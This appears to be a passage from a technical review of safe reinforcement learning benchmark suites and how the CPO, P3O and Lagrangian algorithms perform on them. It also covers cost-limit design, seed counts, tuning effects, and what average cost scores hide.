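Safety Gym gave researchers a common but narrow test, with three robots on a flat floor, three tasks, and costs for unsafe contacts. It also depended on software that was hard to obtain and later hard to install. Later suites fixed the software problems, added robots and dangers, or covered tasks outside robotics. They kept the format of a reward, a separate cost and a limit on that cost, but the same limit, such as 25, can mean very different things in different suites.

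### Free and working software

MuJoCo, the physics simulator behind Safety Gym, was proprietary and needed a licence. To avoid this requirement, Sven Gronauer of the Technical University of Munich built an alternative on PyBullet, a free physics engine. Gronauer (2022) acknowledges in *Bullet-Safety-Gym* that this reason had largely disappeared by publication, because DeepMind had bought MuJoCo and announced an open-source release for 2022. The suite was still useful because it brought tasks from several research groups into one code base, including Circle and Gather from the CPO paper.

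Safety Gym still had problems after MuJoCo became free, because it controls the simulator through mujoco-py, a Python package that requires particular compiler versions and has had no updates or support since 2021. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium*, which uses MuJoCo directly and can be installed with one command. It was still in use in 2025, when another suite's developers trained an agent on Safety-Gymnasium's version of PointGoal1 through the OmniSafe library.

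Safety-Gymnasium reuses task names from Safety Gym, but the tasks are not identical. Ji and colleagues adjusted the Point and Car robots because both oscillated too much while running. PointGoal1 scores from the two suites are therefore not strictly comparable.

### More robots and more kinds of danger

Bullet-Safety-Gym combines four robots (a ball, a car, a four-rotor drone and a four-legged ant) with four tasks, which makes 16 environments. The tasks are Circle, Gather, Run and Reach, which resembles Safety Gym's Goal task.

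In Run, the robot earns reward for running along an avenue between two boundaries. The boundaries aren't solid, but the robot incurs a cost when it crosses them. It also incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed threshold, which differs between robots. Gronauer notes that policies in Run overshoot the cost limit after only a few updates, so an algorithm must make large cuts in cost early in training.

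Bullet-Safety-Gym measures safety only at the end of training. Gronauer assumed a controller would learn in simulation and then move to a real robot, where only the final policy can do harm. He also switches off the random variation in the robot's actions before measuring the final policy. Removing the variation is sensible for a real machine, but it rules out policies that need to randomise, such as the best one in the earlier two-route example.

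Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) built *GUARD* on Safety Gym's code to widen the choice of robots, tasks and constraints. They objected that Safety Gym had no drones or robot arms, no tasks such as chasing or defending, and only simple contact between objects. GUARD has seven tasks and eight types of constraint. The constraints differ in whether the robot can pass through the dangerous object, whether the object moves, and whether it lies on the floor or in three-dimensional space.

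GUARD adds tasks in which a robot, such as a drone, must reach a target in three dimensions. The designer chooses what the robot must avoid on the way. A violation means entering a forbidden region if the drone can fly through the danger, as with Safety Gym's hazards, or colliding with it if it is a solid object. Zhao and colleagues describe the new robots as high-dimensional, but movement off the floor is the larger change, since Safety Gym's Doggo already had twelve joint controls, more than the ten of GUARD's two-legged Walker.

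GUARD also includes algorithms that treat a limit differently from CPO. One of them, the safety layer, checks every action before the robot carries it out and replaces an unsafe action with the nearest one it predicts to be safe. Suppose the present cost is 0.1, each unit of acceleration adds 0.2, and the limit is 0.3. If the policy proposes an acceleration of 2, the layer reduces it to 1. Because this limit applies at every step, rather than to the expected total as in CPO, a robot can't make up for a dangerous moment by being careful later. The layer uses a linear prediction of cost, and it can let an unsafe action through if that prediction is wrong.

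All of GUARD's algorithms build on TRPO and use networks of the same size, so differences in their scores come from how they handle safety. Zhao and colleagues also say that every algorithm inherits TRPO's performance guarantee. This can't be right for CPO when it starts far over the safety limit, because its recovery step ignores reward.

### Speed limits and finger joints

Safety-Gymnasium kept Safety Gym's three tasks and robots, and added an ant and a racing car. Its velocity tasks use a different set of simulated bodies, including a humanoid, a swimmer and a one-legged hopper. The robot earns more reward by moving forward faster, but has to respect a speed limit. In a plane, the suite calculates speed from the two components of velocity as

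speed = √(v_x² + v_y²).

The speed limit in these tasks is a proxy for the harm that a fast robot might do. There are no obstacles, and the robot can measure its own speed at any moment, so the tasks test whether the robot can stay under the limit more than they test perception or planning.

Another group of tasks uses two robotic hands in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs many copies of an environment in parallel on a graphics processor. A ball drops near the right hand, which must catch it and throw it to the left hand, and the left hand must put it at a target. The reward at each step is

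r = exp(−0.2(α·d_p + d_r))

where d_p is the ball's distance from the target, d_r is the difference between its orientation and the required one, and α sets the balance between them. The reward is 1 when both differences are zero and shrinks towards zero as they grow.

The cost depends on the hand's joint angles, not on the ball. In the Safety Joint version, one joint of the forefinger can turn 20 degrees either way but is allowed only 10, and each step outside the allowed range has a cost of 1. The limit is a rule about how to use the hand, and exceeding it doesn't damage anything in the simulation. Safety Finger limits three joints in this way, and the cost is still 1 per step whether one joint is out of range or all three are.

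Safety-Gymnasium also has multi-agent tasks in which several policies control parts of the same body. For example, two agents may each control half of an ant's legs. The agents share one reward, but the formal model gives each agent its own costs and limits. The ant can therefore move well even when the joint policy is infeasible because one agent has exceeded its cost limit.

### Learning from a camera

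In most of these tasks, the robot receives a short list of numbers about nearby objects, whereas cars and household robots often have to identify hazards from images. Safety-Gymnasium offers tasks with colour images, with or without depth information. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) argue that these are still navigation tasks on a flat surface, where hazards stand still or follow fixed paths.

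HASARD uses ViZDoom, a research platform based on the shooting game Doom. The agent sees a first-person image of 160 by 120 pixels with a 90-degree field of view, so it may have to remember a danger that is now behind it. HASARD has six environments, each with three difficulty levels. Higher levels add new problems as well as more obstacles. In one environment, the agent collects medical supplies and avoids harmful items. At levels 2 and 3 of this environment, the lights periodically go out, and the agent can wait, rely on memory or look for night-vision goggles.

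Precipice Plunge shows how HASARD calculates reward and cost. The agent must get to the bottom of a cave and earns 0.05 for each unit of depth. A fall of up to 96 units is harmless. Beyond that, the damage is

damage = 0.1 × (distance fallen − 96)

and the cost is the health the agent loses. At level 1 the agent can walk down a staircase with steps of 24 units, or drop four steps at once without harm. If it jumps 196 units, it earns 9.8 and incurs a cost of 10. Taking the stairs over the same height earns the same 9.8 at no cost, but takes longer.

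This cost reflects severity, unlike Safety Gym's, which is the same however hard the robot collides. Summing it still loses information, because a total of 50 could come from one fall of 596 units or from 50 falls of 106 units each.

Detonator's Dilemma combines two kinds of harm in one number. The agent earns 1 for each barrel it explodes, and the cost is

number of neutral creatures killed + 0.04 × health the agent loses.

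Killing one creature therefore counts as much as the agent losing 25 points of health. The designer has to choose this ratio, and an agent can cause more of one harm and less of the other while staying within its limit. Tomilin and colleagues suggest splitting the cost into two constraints in future work.

HASARD also has a version with hard constraints, where the limit is zero and a violation has immediate consequences. In Volcanic Venture, the agent collects items among pools of lava. Under the ordinary constraint, it starts with 1,000 health points and loses one for each step on lava, so it can cross a pool to reach an item. Under the hard constraint, the first touch takes all its health and ends the episode. The agent then can't earn any more reward, so even an algorithm that ignores cost has a reason to avoid lava.

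HASARD's simple graphics make training fast. On the same hardware, HASARD processed about 54,000 frames per second and Safety-Gymnasium about 180. Much of the difference may come from the training software, since HASARD used a system designed for parallel simulation and Safety-Gymnasium ran with OmniSafe's default settings. The simple graphics also make HASARD less realistic, and Tomilin and colleagues say that an agent that excels in it would be far from ready to drive a car.

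### Power stations and supply chains

*SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) moved the constrained problem from robotics to operations research, the study of planning and scheduling decisions. The tasks in its nine environments include managing stock, blending chemicals, maintaining compressors and running a power grid. Many decisions mix on-or-off choices with continuous quantities, and a decision can restrict what is possible several steps later.

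In the unit commitment environment, the agent runs five power generators for 24 hours. Each hour it receives the generators' recent history, their present output and a forecast of demand, then decides which generators to run and how much power each should produce. The reward is the negative of the operating cost, which includes fuel, starting and stopping generators, and penalties for failing to supply customers or keep enough power in reserve. The safety cost covers violations of the generators' minimum on and off times, the limits on how fast their output can change, and the maximum capacity of transmission lines.

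The program corrects decisions that break the timing or rate rules before they take effect. For example, suppose a generator is producing 100 megawatts and can increase its output by at most 30 megawatts in an hour. If the agent requests 160, the environment limits the output to 130 and adds a penalty to the safety cost. A violation of these rules is therefore a request that the simulated equipment can't carry out and never does. On a real grid, the result of such a request would depend on whether another system corrected it.

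Leaving customers without power lowers the reward in this environment but does not count towards the safety cost, so a policy could cause a blackout and still be feasible. In the suite's environment for planning new power stations, failing to meet a region's demand does count as a safety cost. Designers choose whether a failure counts as poor performance or unsafe behaviour, and in this suite they chose differently for the two environments.

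Most of SafeOR-Gym is deterministic, so the same decisions always have the same results. Real demand and equipment are less predictable. Ramanujam and colleagues added one version of the maintenance task with random machine failures, but kept the rest deterministic because existing algorithms already had trouble with the deterministic problems.

### What a limit of 25 allows

In Safety Gym, a limit of 25 allows unsafe contact for 2.5% of an episode on average. This is easy to picture when the hazard is a circle marked on the floor.

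For a speed limit, the same number measures time spent speeding. If each step above the threshold adds a cost of 1, then 25 steps just over the threshold count the same as 25 steps at twice the permitted speed. The share of an episode that a robot may spend speeding also depends on the episode's length. Bullet-Safety-Gym sets a limit of 25 for every robot in Run, but the ball's episodes last at most 250 steps and the ant's at most 1,000. If speeding is the only violation, the ball may speed for 10% of a full-length episode and the ant for 2.5%.

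The numerical limit for an operating rule may have no natural meaning. Ramanujam and colleagues also use a limit of 25, but an episode of the unit commitment task has only 24 hourly steps. If each hour with a violation added a penalty of 1, a policy that broke a rule every hour would still be feasible. The limit has an effect only if the penalties are large enough, so its strictness depends on how the designer scales them, and doubling every penalty has the same effect as halving the limit.

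Allowing a certain average violation also suits some operating rules poorly. A robot that briefly enters a marked circle takes a risk but may do no harm, whereas a schedule that requires an impossible change in output can't be carried out, even if it follows the rules for the rest of the day. SafeOR-Gym nevertheless counts an environment as solved to "reasonable optimality" if the reward is within 35% of the best possible and the violation is below 25.

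Gurobi, a conventional optimisation program, can solve SafeOR-Gym's deterministic problems while obeying every constraint, so their best possible reward is known. This is a better reference point than Safety Gym's, which is the score of a PPO agent that ignores cost. HASARD compares its agents with a human player's average score over ten episodes per environment, which is only a lower bound on the best possible score.

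### The suites compared

The papers sometimes describe each other's suites, and their own, unreliably. Zhao and colleagues count 11 robots in their list of GUARD's contributions but 8 in their description of its test suite. Tomilin and colleagues classify Safety Gym as random and Safety-Gymnasium as not random, although Safety-Gymnasium inherited Safety Gym's tasks with their random layouts. They also name the wrong engine for Safety Gym.

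The table includes safe-control-gym (2022), a suite of tasks that involve balancing a pole on a cart and flying simple drones. Zhao and colleagues criticise the suite for its very simple dynamics. The last column shows which of the two algorithms comes with each suite or its accompanying code.

| Suite | Year | Simulator | Task families | Observations | Form of cost | CPO or P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
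| Safety Gym | 2019 | MuJoCo | navigation, buttons, pushing | robot motion, simulated lidar | 1 per step with any unsafe contact | CPO |
| Bullet-Safety-Gym | 2022 | PyBullet | Circle, Gather, Reach, Run | robot state, distance sensors | leaving a zone, touching hazards, speeding | CPO |
| safe-control-gym | 2022 | PyBullet | balancing, following a path | robot state | limits on states and controls | neither |
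| GUARD | 2023 | MuJoCo | seven tasks, including reaching, chasing and defending | robot sensors | eight types of constraint, some in three dimensions | CPO |
| Safety-Gymnasium | 2023 | MuJoCo, Isaac Gym | navigation, velocity, vision, multi-agent, robotic hands | sensor readings or images | unsafe contact, speed, joint angles | CPO |
| HASARD | 2025 | ViZDoom | six first-person game tasks | images | lost health, harm to others, wrong items, excess load | P3O |
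| SafeOR-Gym | 2025 | the equations of each planning problem | energy, production, stock, maintenance | stocks, equipment status, forecasts | penalties for broken operating rules | both, through OmniSafe |

Safety-Gymnasium's own algorithm library, SafePO, includes CPO but not P3O. Researchers can still train P3O on its tasks through OmniSafe.

For the P3O baseline in HASARD, Tomilin and colleagues cite the 2022 paper by Zhang, Shen and colleagues, but they describe P3O as using "off-policy corrections", which usually means adjustments for learning from older data. The 2022 algorithm learns only from the current policy's data, so the description better fits the unrelated algorithm with the same abbreviation. This may be only a wording error.

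## CPO and P3O under shared code, 2023 to 2026

The inventors of CPO and P3O helped produce the early scores for both algorithms. From 2023, other researchers ran the algorithms in shared libraries, where all methods use similar networks and the same measurements. Few of these tests cover both. Of the two, Ji and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues tested only CPO, and Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) tested only P3O in *CRAX*. Belouadah and colleagues compared both with their own algorithm, CSPO.

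### Where CPO keeps to the limit

Ji and colleagues checked SafePO, the library they released with Safety-Gymnasium, by comparing its version of CPO with two older ones, OpenAI's from the Safety Gym release and one by Gronauer. They trained each version on the same ten tasks with a cost limit of 25 and three seeds. In the table, a return of 1 equals ordinary PPO's return, and a cost of 1 equals the limit. Tasks whose names end in "Vel" have a speed limit.

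| Task | SafePO return | SafePO cost | OpenAI return | OpenAI cost | Gronauer return | Gronauer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.08 | 1.75 | 0.34 | 3.65 | −0.06 | 3.30 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.78 | 1.63 | 0.94 | 2.49 | 0.46 | 1.25 |
| PointButton1 | 0.12 | 1.61 | 0.70 | 3.01 | 0.03 | 3.25 |
| PointGoal1 | 0.78 | 1.10 | 0.81 | 1.99 | 0.28 | 2.05 |
| AntVel | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 1.09 |
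| HalfCheetahVel | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.30 | 1.13 | 0.31 | 0.97 |
| HopperVel | 0.73 | 0.48 | 0.35 | 0.93 | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| HumanoidVel | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| SwimmerVel | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.38 | 1.11 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| Walker2dVel | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.44 | 1.85 | 0.05 | 0.67 |

All three versions of CPO exceeded the cost limit on all four navigation tasks. SafePO's version met the limit on all six velocity tasks, Gronauer's on five and OpenAI's on three. Whether CPO met the limit therefore depended largely on the type of task, but the code had a large effect on how far CPO exceeded it. On CarButton1, the cost with OpenAI's code was about twice the cost with SafePO's.

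The Lagrangian baseline's results also vary with the code. On PointGoal1, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 1.50 in SafePO and 0.77 in OpenAI's code, so whether it looks safe on that task depends on the library.

Ji and colleagues summarize each version by its average return divided by its average cost, which is 0.56 for SafePO, 0.27 for OpenAI's code and 0.17 for Gronauer's. This ratio is a poor measure for a constrained problem because it keeps improving as cost falls below the limit, where further reductions don't count as better performance. Part of SafePO's lead comes from keeping cost below the limit, as on HumanoidVel.

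They also ran SafePO on 26 single-agent tasks. CPO met the limit of 25 on 8 of the 20 navigation tasks and all 6 velocity tasks. PPO-Lagrangian met it on 14 navigation and 5 velocity tasks, and TRPO-Lagrangian on 8 and 4. With results within the limit counted as zero, the average excess was about 11 for CPO, 8 for TRPO-Lagrangian and 4.5 for PPO-Lagrangian. CPO still has the largest excess of the three, but the gap is far smaller than in 2019, when its violation score was more than 30 times that of TRPO-Lagrangian.

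In 2019, CPO's violations with Doggo were slightly worse than PPO's. In SafePO, CPO stayed within the cost limit on three of the four Doggo tasks. On DoggoGoal1, its return was 0.30 of PPO's and its cost was half the limit, the best result of any algorithm that met the limit. The earlier failure with Doggo was therefore not inherent to CPO, although the 2019 test also included harder levels.

The Circle tasks have the same basic design as those of 2017, on which CPO controlled cost better than PDO, a close relative of TRPO-Lagrangian. In SafePO, CPO exceeded the cost limit on four of the five Circle tasks and TRPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on all five, with similar average costs of about 1.6 and 1.7 times the limit. These results support neither the 2017 claim that CPO is better nor the clear Lagrangian advantage of 2019. They are also evidence against the idea that scattered obstacles alone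 cause CPO's failures, since the danger in Circle is a boundary.

One advantage of CPO was that its cost fluctuated less during training than PPO-Lagrangian's, which was more often far above or below the limit.

In GUARD, Zhao and colleagues set a stricter target cost of zero for every algorithm, which neither CPO nor the Lagrangian methods could reliably reach. CPO earned about as much reward as unconstrained TRPO on every type of task. It struggled to learn a safe policy in Chase, where the robot follows moving targets, and it controlled cost less well with more complex robots. Averaged over four selected tests, the Lagrangian methods were the safest, but they gave up much more reward with the complex robots.

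CPO's high reward under a limit of zero is surprising. Any policy with a positive expected cost exceeds that limit, so CPO should often need its recovery step, which ignores reward. One possible explanation, which the GUARD experiments do not test, is that CPO's linear prediction overestimated how much cost a single update could remove. CPO would then have computed a step that seemed feasible and kept optimizing reward, even when no single update could meet the limit.

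### CPO and P3O on the same task

Belouadah and colleagues ran CPO and P3O in OmniSafe on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds, 10 million steps per run and a limit of 25. They reported interquartile means, which leave out the lowest and highest quarters of the results.

The Hopper velocity task gives a direct comparison:

| Algorithm | Return | Cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | 1,255 ± 246 | 24.4 ± 1.7 |
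| CPO | 1,639 ± 102 | 28.1 ± 3.5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 607 ± 475 | 22.6 ± 7.1 |
| CSPO | 1,692 ± 70 | 7.1 ± 6.1 |

CPO's return was 31% higher than P3O's, but its average cost was over the limit of 25, so P3O ranks higher under the Safety Gym rule. The interval for CPO's cost includes the limit, so the ranking is a weak basis for preferring P3O. CSPO's return was slightly higher than CPO's, at a quarter of the cost. Evidently, a high return on this task doesn't require much speeding, and P3O didn't find a better policy that was well within the limit.

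The result also shows how much an evaluation of CPO can depend on the library. CPO's cost per episode on HopperVel was 12 in SafePO (0.48 of the limit) and 28 in OmniSafe.

The CSPO paper's scores for CPO on other tasks resemble SafePO's. CPO mostly stays within the limit on the velocity tasks but reaches or exceeds it on the navigation tasks.

| Task | CPO return | CPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian cost | CSPO return | CSPO cost |
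|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, velocity | 3,056 | 19.6 | 3,134 | 24.3 | 3,232 | 24.5 |
| Humanoid, velocity | 6,213 | 18.3 | 6,415 | 25.5 | 6,497 | 18.0 |
| CarButton | 0.85 | 33.3 | 0.52 | 25.8 | 0.70 | 23.4 |
| CarGoal | 26.67 | 27.4 | 27.70 | 26.8 | 27.11 | 24.0 |
| PointButton | 7.02 | 25.0 | 9.05 | 24.1 | 10.15 | 24.4 |
| PointGoal | 22.58 | 26.9 | 21.78 | 22.0 | 23.79 | 23.7 |

Apart from CarButton, CPO's excesses here are small, at most 2.4 above the limit. On CarGoal, PPO-Lagrangian missed the limit by nearly as much.

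Belouadah and colleagues had an interest in CSPO doing well, and their set-up gave it an advantage. They chose different values of CSPO's main safety setting for the navigation and velocity tasks, but list only one configuration for each competitor. For P3O, they used the original paper's penalty factor of 20. They also ran it in OmniSafe, whose widely used implementation of P3O has a different loss from the published one. The Hopper score is therefore evidence about that implementation more than about the 2022 algorithm.

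### P3O in the CRAX benchmark

CRAX gives the largest independent test of P3O. It runs the physics and the learning on a graphics processor (GPU), with thousands of copies of an environment at once. On the same machine, Safety-Gymnasium peaked at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, while CRAX reached about 340,000 with a humanoid and around a million in two simpler tasks. Safety-Gymnasium was faster with only a few copies.

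Tomilin and colleagues used this speed to train each algorithm for 500 million steps, 50 times as many as the Point and Car runs of 2019. They tested eight environments at three levels of difficulty, usually with ten seeds, and set the cost limit at 25 per episode throughout. The evaluation took two weeks on one GPU, and they estimate that the same evaluation would take close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

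| Environment | Task | What incurs a cost | Level 1 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | reach a series of goals | entering danger zones, hitting solid obstacles | 12 zones | 12 zones, 8 obstacles |
| Point Circle | circle a fixed point | leaving the arena, entering a hazard | wider arena, no hazards | narrower arena, 2 hazards |
| Point Push | push a block to a goal | hazards, as in Point Goal | goal stands still | goal moves |
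| Humanoid Velocity | run forward | exceeding a speed limit | 1.41 metres per second | 0.71 metres per second |
| Humanoid Height | move forward under a low ceiling | rising too high | 1.30 metres | 1.00 metre |
| Spider Lift | walk on six legs with some feet raised | a restricted foot touching the floor | 2 restricted feet | 4 restricted feet |
| Walker Pathway | walk along a path | stepping into a danger zone, falling | gaps of up to 6 metres | gaps of up to 2 metres |
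| Reacher Reach | move a two-part arm to a target | any part of the arm crossing a hazard | 4 hazards | 10 hazards |

The Goal and Push tasks in CRAX are harder than the Safety-Gymnasium tasks of the same names, so scores from the two suites aren't comparable. To check the new simulator, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on nearly the same ant velocity task in both suites. In both, the return approached 3,000 and the cost fluctuated around 25, but the agent reached its final return in about half as many steps in CRAX.

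The comparison included eight algorithms, but not CPO. PPO ignores cost, while PPO-Cost subtracts it from the reward with a fixed weight of 1. Sauté shows the agent how much of its cost allowance remains. CRPO improves the reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and lowers the cost otherwise. The others were P3O, FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version.

### Two rankings from one set of results

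The 24 cases cover eight environments at three levels each. Tomilin and colleagues call a policy safe if its average cost is below 25. An algorithm wins a case if its policy has the highest return among the safe ones.

| Algorithm | Wins | Safe cases | Share safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 17 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 20 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 14 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 23 | 96% |
| PPO | 2 | 3 | 12% |
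| PPO-PID | 1 | 19 | 79% |
| PPO-Cost | 1 | 12 | 50% |
| Sauté | 1 | 6 | 25% |

P3O has the most wins, and PPO-Lagrangian has the most safe cases. The rankings differ because only one algorithm can win a case, while any number can be safe. On Point Push at level 3, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 5.8 with a cost of 24.9, and FOCOPS earned 40.8 with a cost of 24.3. Both count as safe, but only FOCOPS gets the win.

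P3O was unsafe in seven cases, all with the Point robot: once in Goal and at every level of Push and Circle. It exceeded the limit narrowly in these cases, with costs from 25.2 to 29.0. PPO-Lagrangian was unsafe in only one case, with a cost of 25.3.

A sharp cut-off turns such small differences into wins and losses. On Point Goal at level 3, P3O won with a return of 56.0 and a cost of 23.5, while FOCOPS had a higher return of 63.6 but was disqualified because its cost was 26.6. With a cut-off of 27, the same results would give P3O 7 wins, FOCOPS 6 and CRPO 5. P3O would count as safe in 21 cases instead of 17, and PPO-Lagrangian in all 24.

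Some wins are weak evidence of an algorithm's ability to balance reward and cost. P3O won Spider Lift at level 3 with a return of 0.1, while every other safe algorithm scored 0.0. PPO, which ignored the constraint, earned 15.6. None of the safe algorithms had learned to walk. P3O also won Walker Pathway at level 1, but even PPO stayed within the cost limit there. The constraint hardly mattered, so the task mainly tested ordinary reinforcement learning.

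The count of safe cases has the opposite weakness, because a robot that does nothing can count as safe. For example, FOCOPS was safe at every level of Spider Lift, but its returns were 0.4, 0.1 and 0.0.

From level 1 to level 2 of Point Goal, the returns of PPO, PPO-Lagrangian and CRPO fell, as expected when the goals get smaller and solid obstacles appear. The returns of P3O, FOCOPS and Sauté nearly doubled. P3O's rose from 33.6 to 64.1, more than twice PPO's 30.0 at level 2. P3O could outscore PPO because PPO doesn't always find the best policy, and avoiding solid obstacles may also save time, but neither explains why returns fell for three algorithms and rose for the other three. The runs may have used different task settings. Until someone checks this, P3O's win on Point Goal at level 3 deserves less weight.

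The CRAX scores partly support the 2022 paper on P3O, which reported higher returns for P3O than for PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS in two tasks. In CRAX, P3O had higher returns than PPO-Lagrangian in 19 of the 24 cases and stayed within the limit in 14 of those. Compared with FOCOPS, P3O had higher returns in every case with the Spider, the Walker and the speed-limited humanoid, but lower returns in every case of Goal, Push and Reach. The 2022 paper's clearest result for P3O over FOCOPS came from PointGather, but P3O did worse than FOCOPS in the CRAX tasks that most resemble PointGather.

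### Violations during training

Tomilin and colleagues also measured by how much cost exceeded the limit, on average, during training, and divided this by the limit. Time spent below the limit counts as zero. If the limit is 25 and a run has an average cost of 75 for the first tenth of training, then stays below 25, its score is (75 − 25)/25 × 0.1 = 0.2.

One comparison covered P3O, FOCOPS, PPO-Lagrangian and its PID version at level 1. P3O had the highest violation score in every environment where the algorithms exceeded the limit, except Point Circle. On Humanoid Velocity, it exceeded the limit by more than 25 on average, although its final policy had a cost of only 19.3. But P3O learned fastest on average. Its reward efficiency, a measure of how early in training an algorithm earns high returns, was 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for the PID version.

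The way CRAX sets P3O's penalty factor κ may explain much of this. In the 2022 paper, κ was fixed or only grew. The CRAX program starts it at 0.01, multiplies it by 1.1 when the agent violates the constraint, and can also multiply it by 0.9 to lower it. From 0.01, κ needs 49 increases to pass 1 and 80 to pass 20, the value in the 2022 settings. Until then, an agent can earn reward almost without regard to cost. κ can also fall again once the agent is safe, and if it drops below the Lagrange multiplier, the exact-penalty argument no longer applies. This version of P3O works partly like a Lagrangian method, which is consistent with its narrow misses around 25.

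Experiments with these settings support the explanation. On Point Push, a growth factor of 1.05 gave a return of 63.3 at a cost of 26.2, while a factor of 1.3 gave a return of 28.8 at a cost of 22.5. Raising κ faster made P3O safer but lowered its return. Tomilin and colleagues did not test the simplest version of P3O, which keeps κ constant at 20.

In the same measurements, PPO-PID had a lower violation score than PPO-Lagrangian in every environment where either exceeded the limit. This agrees with the original claim of Stooke and colleagues, which a later test had failed to confirm.

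### Learning from images

Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, P3O and FOCOPS on 64 by 64 pixel colour images instead of lists of numbers. The images came from two cameras, one on the robot and one filming it from outside.

On five of the eight environments, no algorithm learned a useful policy from images. PPO failed too, so the constraint can't have been the main obstacle. The agents saw one image at a time, which doesn't show how fast anything is moving. This may have made walking and running especially hard to learn.

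On Point Goal, Point Push and Point Circle, all four algorithms earned less reward with images from the robot's own camera than with numerical observations, and even less with images from the outside camera. With the outside camera, none of them learned to push the block. The constrained algorithms also had more trouble staying within the safety limit, so their lower reward did not bring a reliable gain in safety.

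### How many seeds are enough?

Two training runs with the same program can end very differently. To measure this, Tomilin and colleagues trained all eight algorithms with 20 seeds on the level 1 environments. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval averaged about 90% of the mean score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it narrowed only slowly with further seeds. With three seeds, an average return of 50 would typically have an interval from 30 to 70.

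A small sample can also make a result look more certain than it is. On Point Push and Reacher Reach, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

These percentages come from CRAX and may not carry over exactly to other benchmarks, but they are a reason to distrust single-task scores. The SafePO comparison used three seeds, as did the 2019 test in each environment. The overall 2019 result is more reliable because it averages 54 runs per algorithm and CPO exceeded the limit by a very large margin.

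P3O's 9% lead over FOCOPS in the 2022 AntCircle test is more doubtful. Their intervals already overlapped in that test, which used five seeds. The typical half-width for five seeds in CRAX is 22%, although the 2022 test reported narrower intervals, with half-widths of about 5% and 9% of the averages.

Ten seeds are also too few to separate the algorithms on every CRAX task. At level 1, the half-width was about 5% for Point Goal and Point Circle but around 30% for Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. P3O had the top score at that level on Spider Lift, with 16.6 to PPO-Lagrangian's 15.5, and on Walker Pathway, with 9,137 to Sauté's 9,095. Both leads are too small to distinguish from chance.

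### The effect of tuning

CRAX took most of its learning settings from software for training walking robots without constraints. These include a PPO clipping range of 0.3 instead of the usual 0.2. Tomilin and colleagues tested smaller ranges in runs of 300 million steps with three seeds. On Point Push at level 1, changing the range had an effect larger than most differences between algorithms.

| Clipping range | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian cost | PPO-PID return | PPO-PID cost | P3O return | P3O cost |
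|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25.3 | 24.6 | 31.4 | 25.2 | 34.0 | 25.3 |
| 0.2 | 74.7 | 25.1 | 75.3 | 24.9 | 66.7 | 25.4 |
| 0.1 | 81.2 | 24.9 | 81.4 | 25.1 | 82.1 | 25.9 |

FOCOPS, which doesn't use clipping, had a return of 50.3 in the same test. It had ranked first on all three levels of Point Push in the main comparison, but the other three algorithms overtook it on level 1 when their clipping range was reduced. Tuning FOCOPS raised its return to 71.2 in a longer run, still below 81. With a clipping range of 0.1, the three clipped algorithms had almost the same return, so their different ways of handling cost made little difference to reward. Only PPO-Lagrangian kept its cost below 25, and it would have won under CRAX's rule.

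The effect was similar on Reacher Reach, where reducing the clipping range from 0.3 to 0.1 raised P3O's return from 28.9 to 116.4 and lowered its cost from 32.2 to 22.1. FOCOPS had a return of 112.9 on the same task. On Point Goal, returns rose much less, from about 34 to 37 for all three clipped algorithms.

P3O's cost was also more sensitive to tuning than the costs of PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS. On Reacher Reach, it exceeded the limit in several configurations and reached 49.8 with a lower learning rate. Zhang and colleagues had reported that P3O was stable over a wide range of κ, but this finding doesn't cover the learning rate or the clipping range.

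A comparison that gives every algorithm the same settings can still be unfair, because a setting can help one algorithm and harm another. For example, the entropy coefficient sets how much a policy is rewarded for keeping its actions varied. Raising it from 0.005 to 0.02 on Point Push increased P3O's return from 34.0 to 74.5 and PPO-Lagrangian's from 25.3 to 70.1, but reduced FOCOPS's from 50.3 to 29.3. This moved FOCOPS from the best of the three to the worst.

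## What the average cost score hides

An average cost doesn't show how the cost is spread between episodes or within them, even when more seeds and better tuning make the average more precise. Suppose a robot's episodes last 1,000 steps, each unsafe step adds 1 to the cost, and two policies both average exactly the limit of 25 per episode. The first policy touches obstacles 25 separate times in every episode, for one step each. The second touches nothing in nine episodes out of ten, then spends 250 consecutive steps inside a hazard in the tenth.

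| Measure | 25 brief contacts in every episode | 250 steps in a hazard, one episode in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per episode | 25 | 25 |
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Chance that an episode costs more than 25 | 0% | 10% |
| Average cost of the worst tenth of episodes | 25 | 250 |
| Longest unsafe run | 1 step | 250 steps |

Both policies are feasible, and if they earn the same return, the Safety Gym rules rank them equally. Which one is more dangerous depends on the hazard. The first policy is harmless if the hazard is a hot surface that damages the robot only after long contact, but it hurts someone in every episode if every contact is a blow to a person.

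### Limits at every step

A limit on total cost suits harms that add up, such as energy use. *Evaluating Model-Free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-Critical Tasks* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) argues that for accidents, the constraint should hold at every decision. Its lead author, Linrui Zhang, had also led the work on P3O.

Setting the limit on an episode's total cost close to zero reportedly often fails to eliminate cost. The agent either stops improving or still incurs some cost, because one mistake in thousands of steps breaks the limit and the total doesn't identify the action responsible. Limiting only the cost of the next step doesn't work either, since a racing car one step from a wall can't stop in time.

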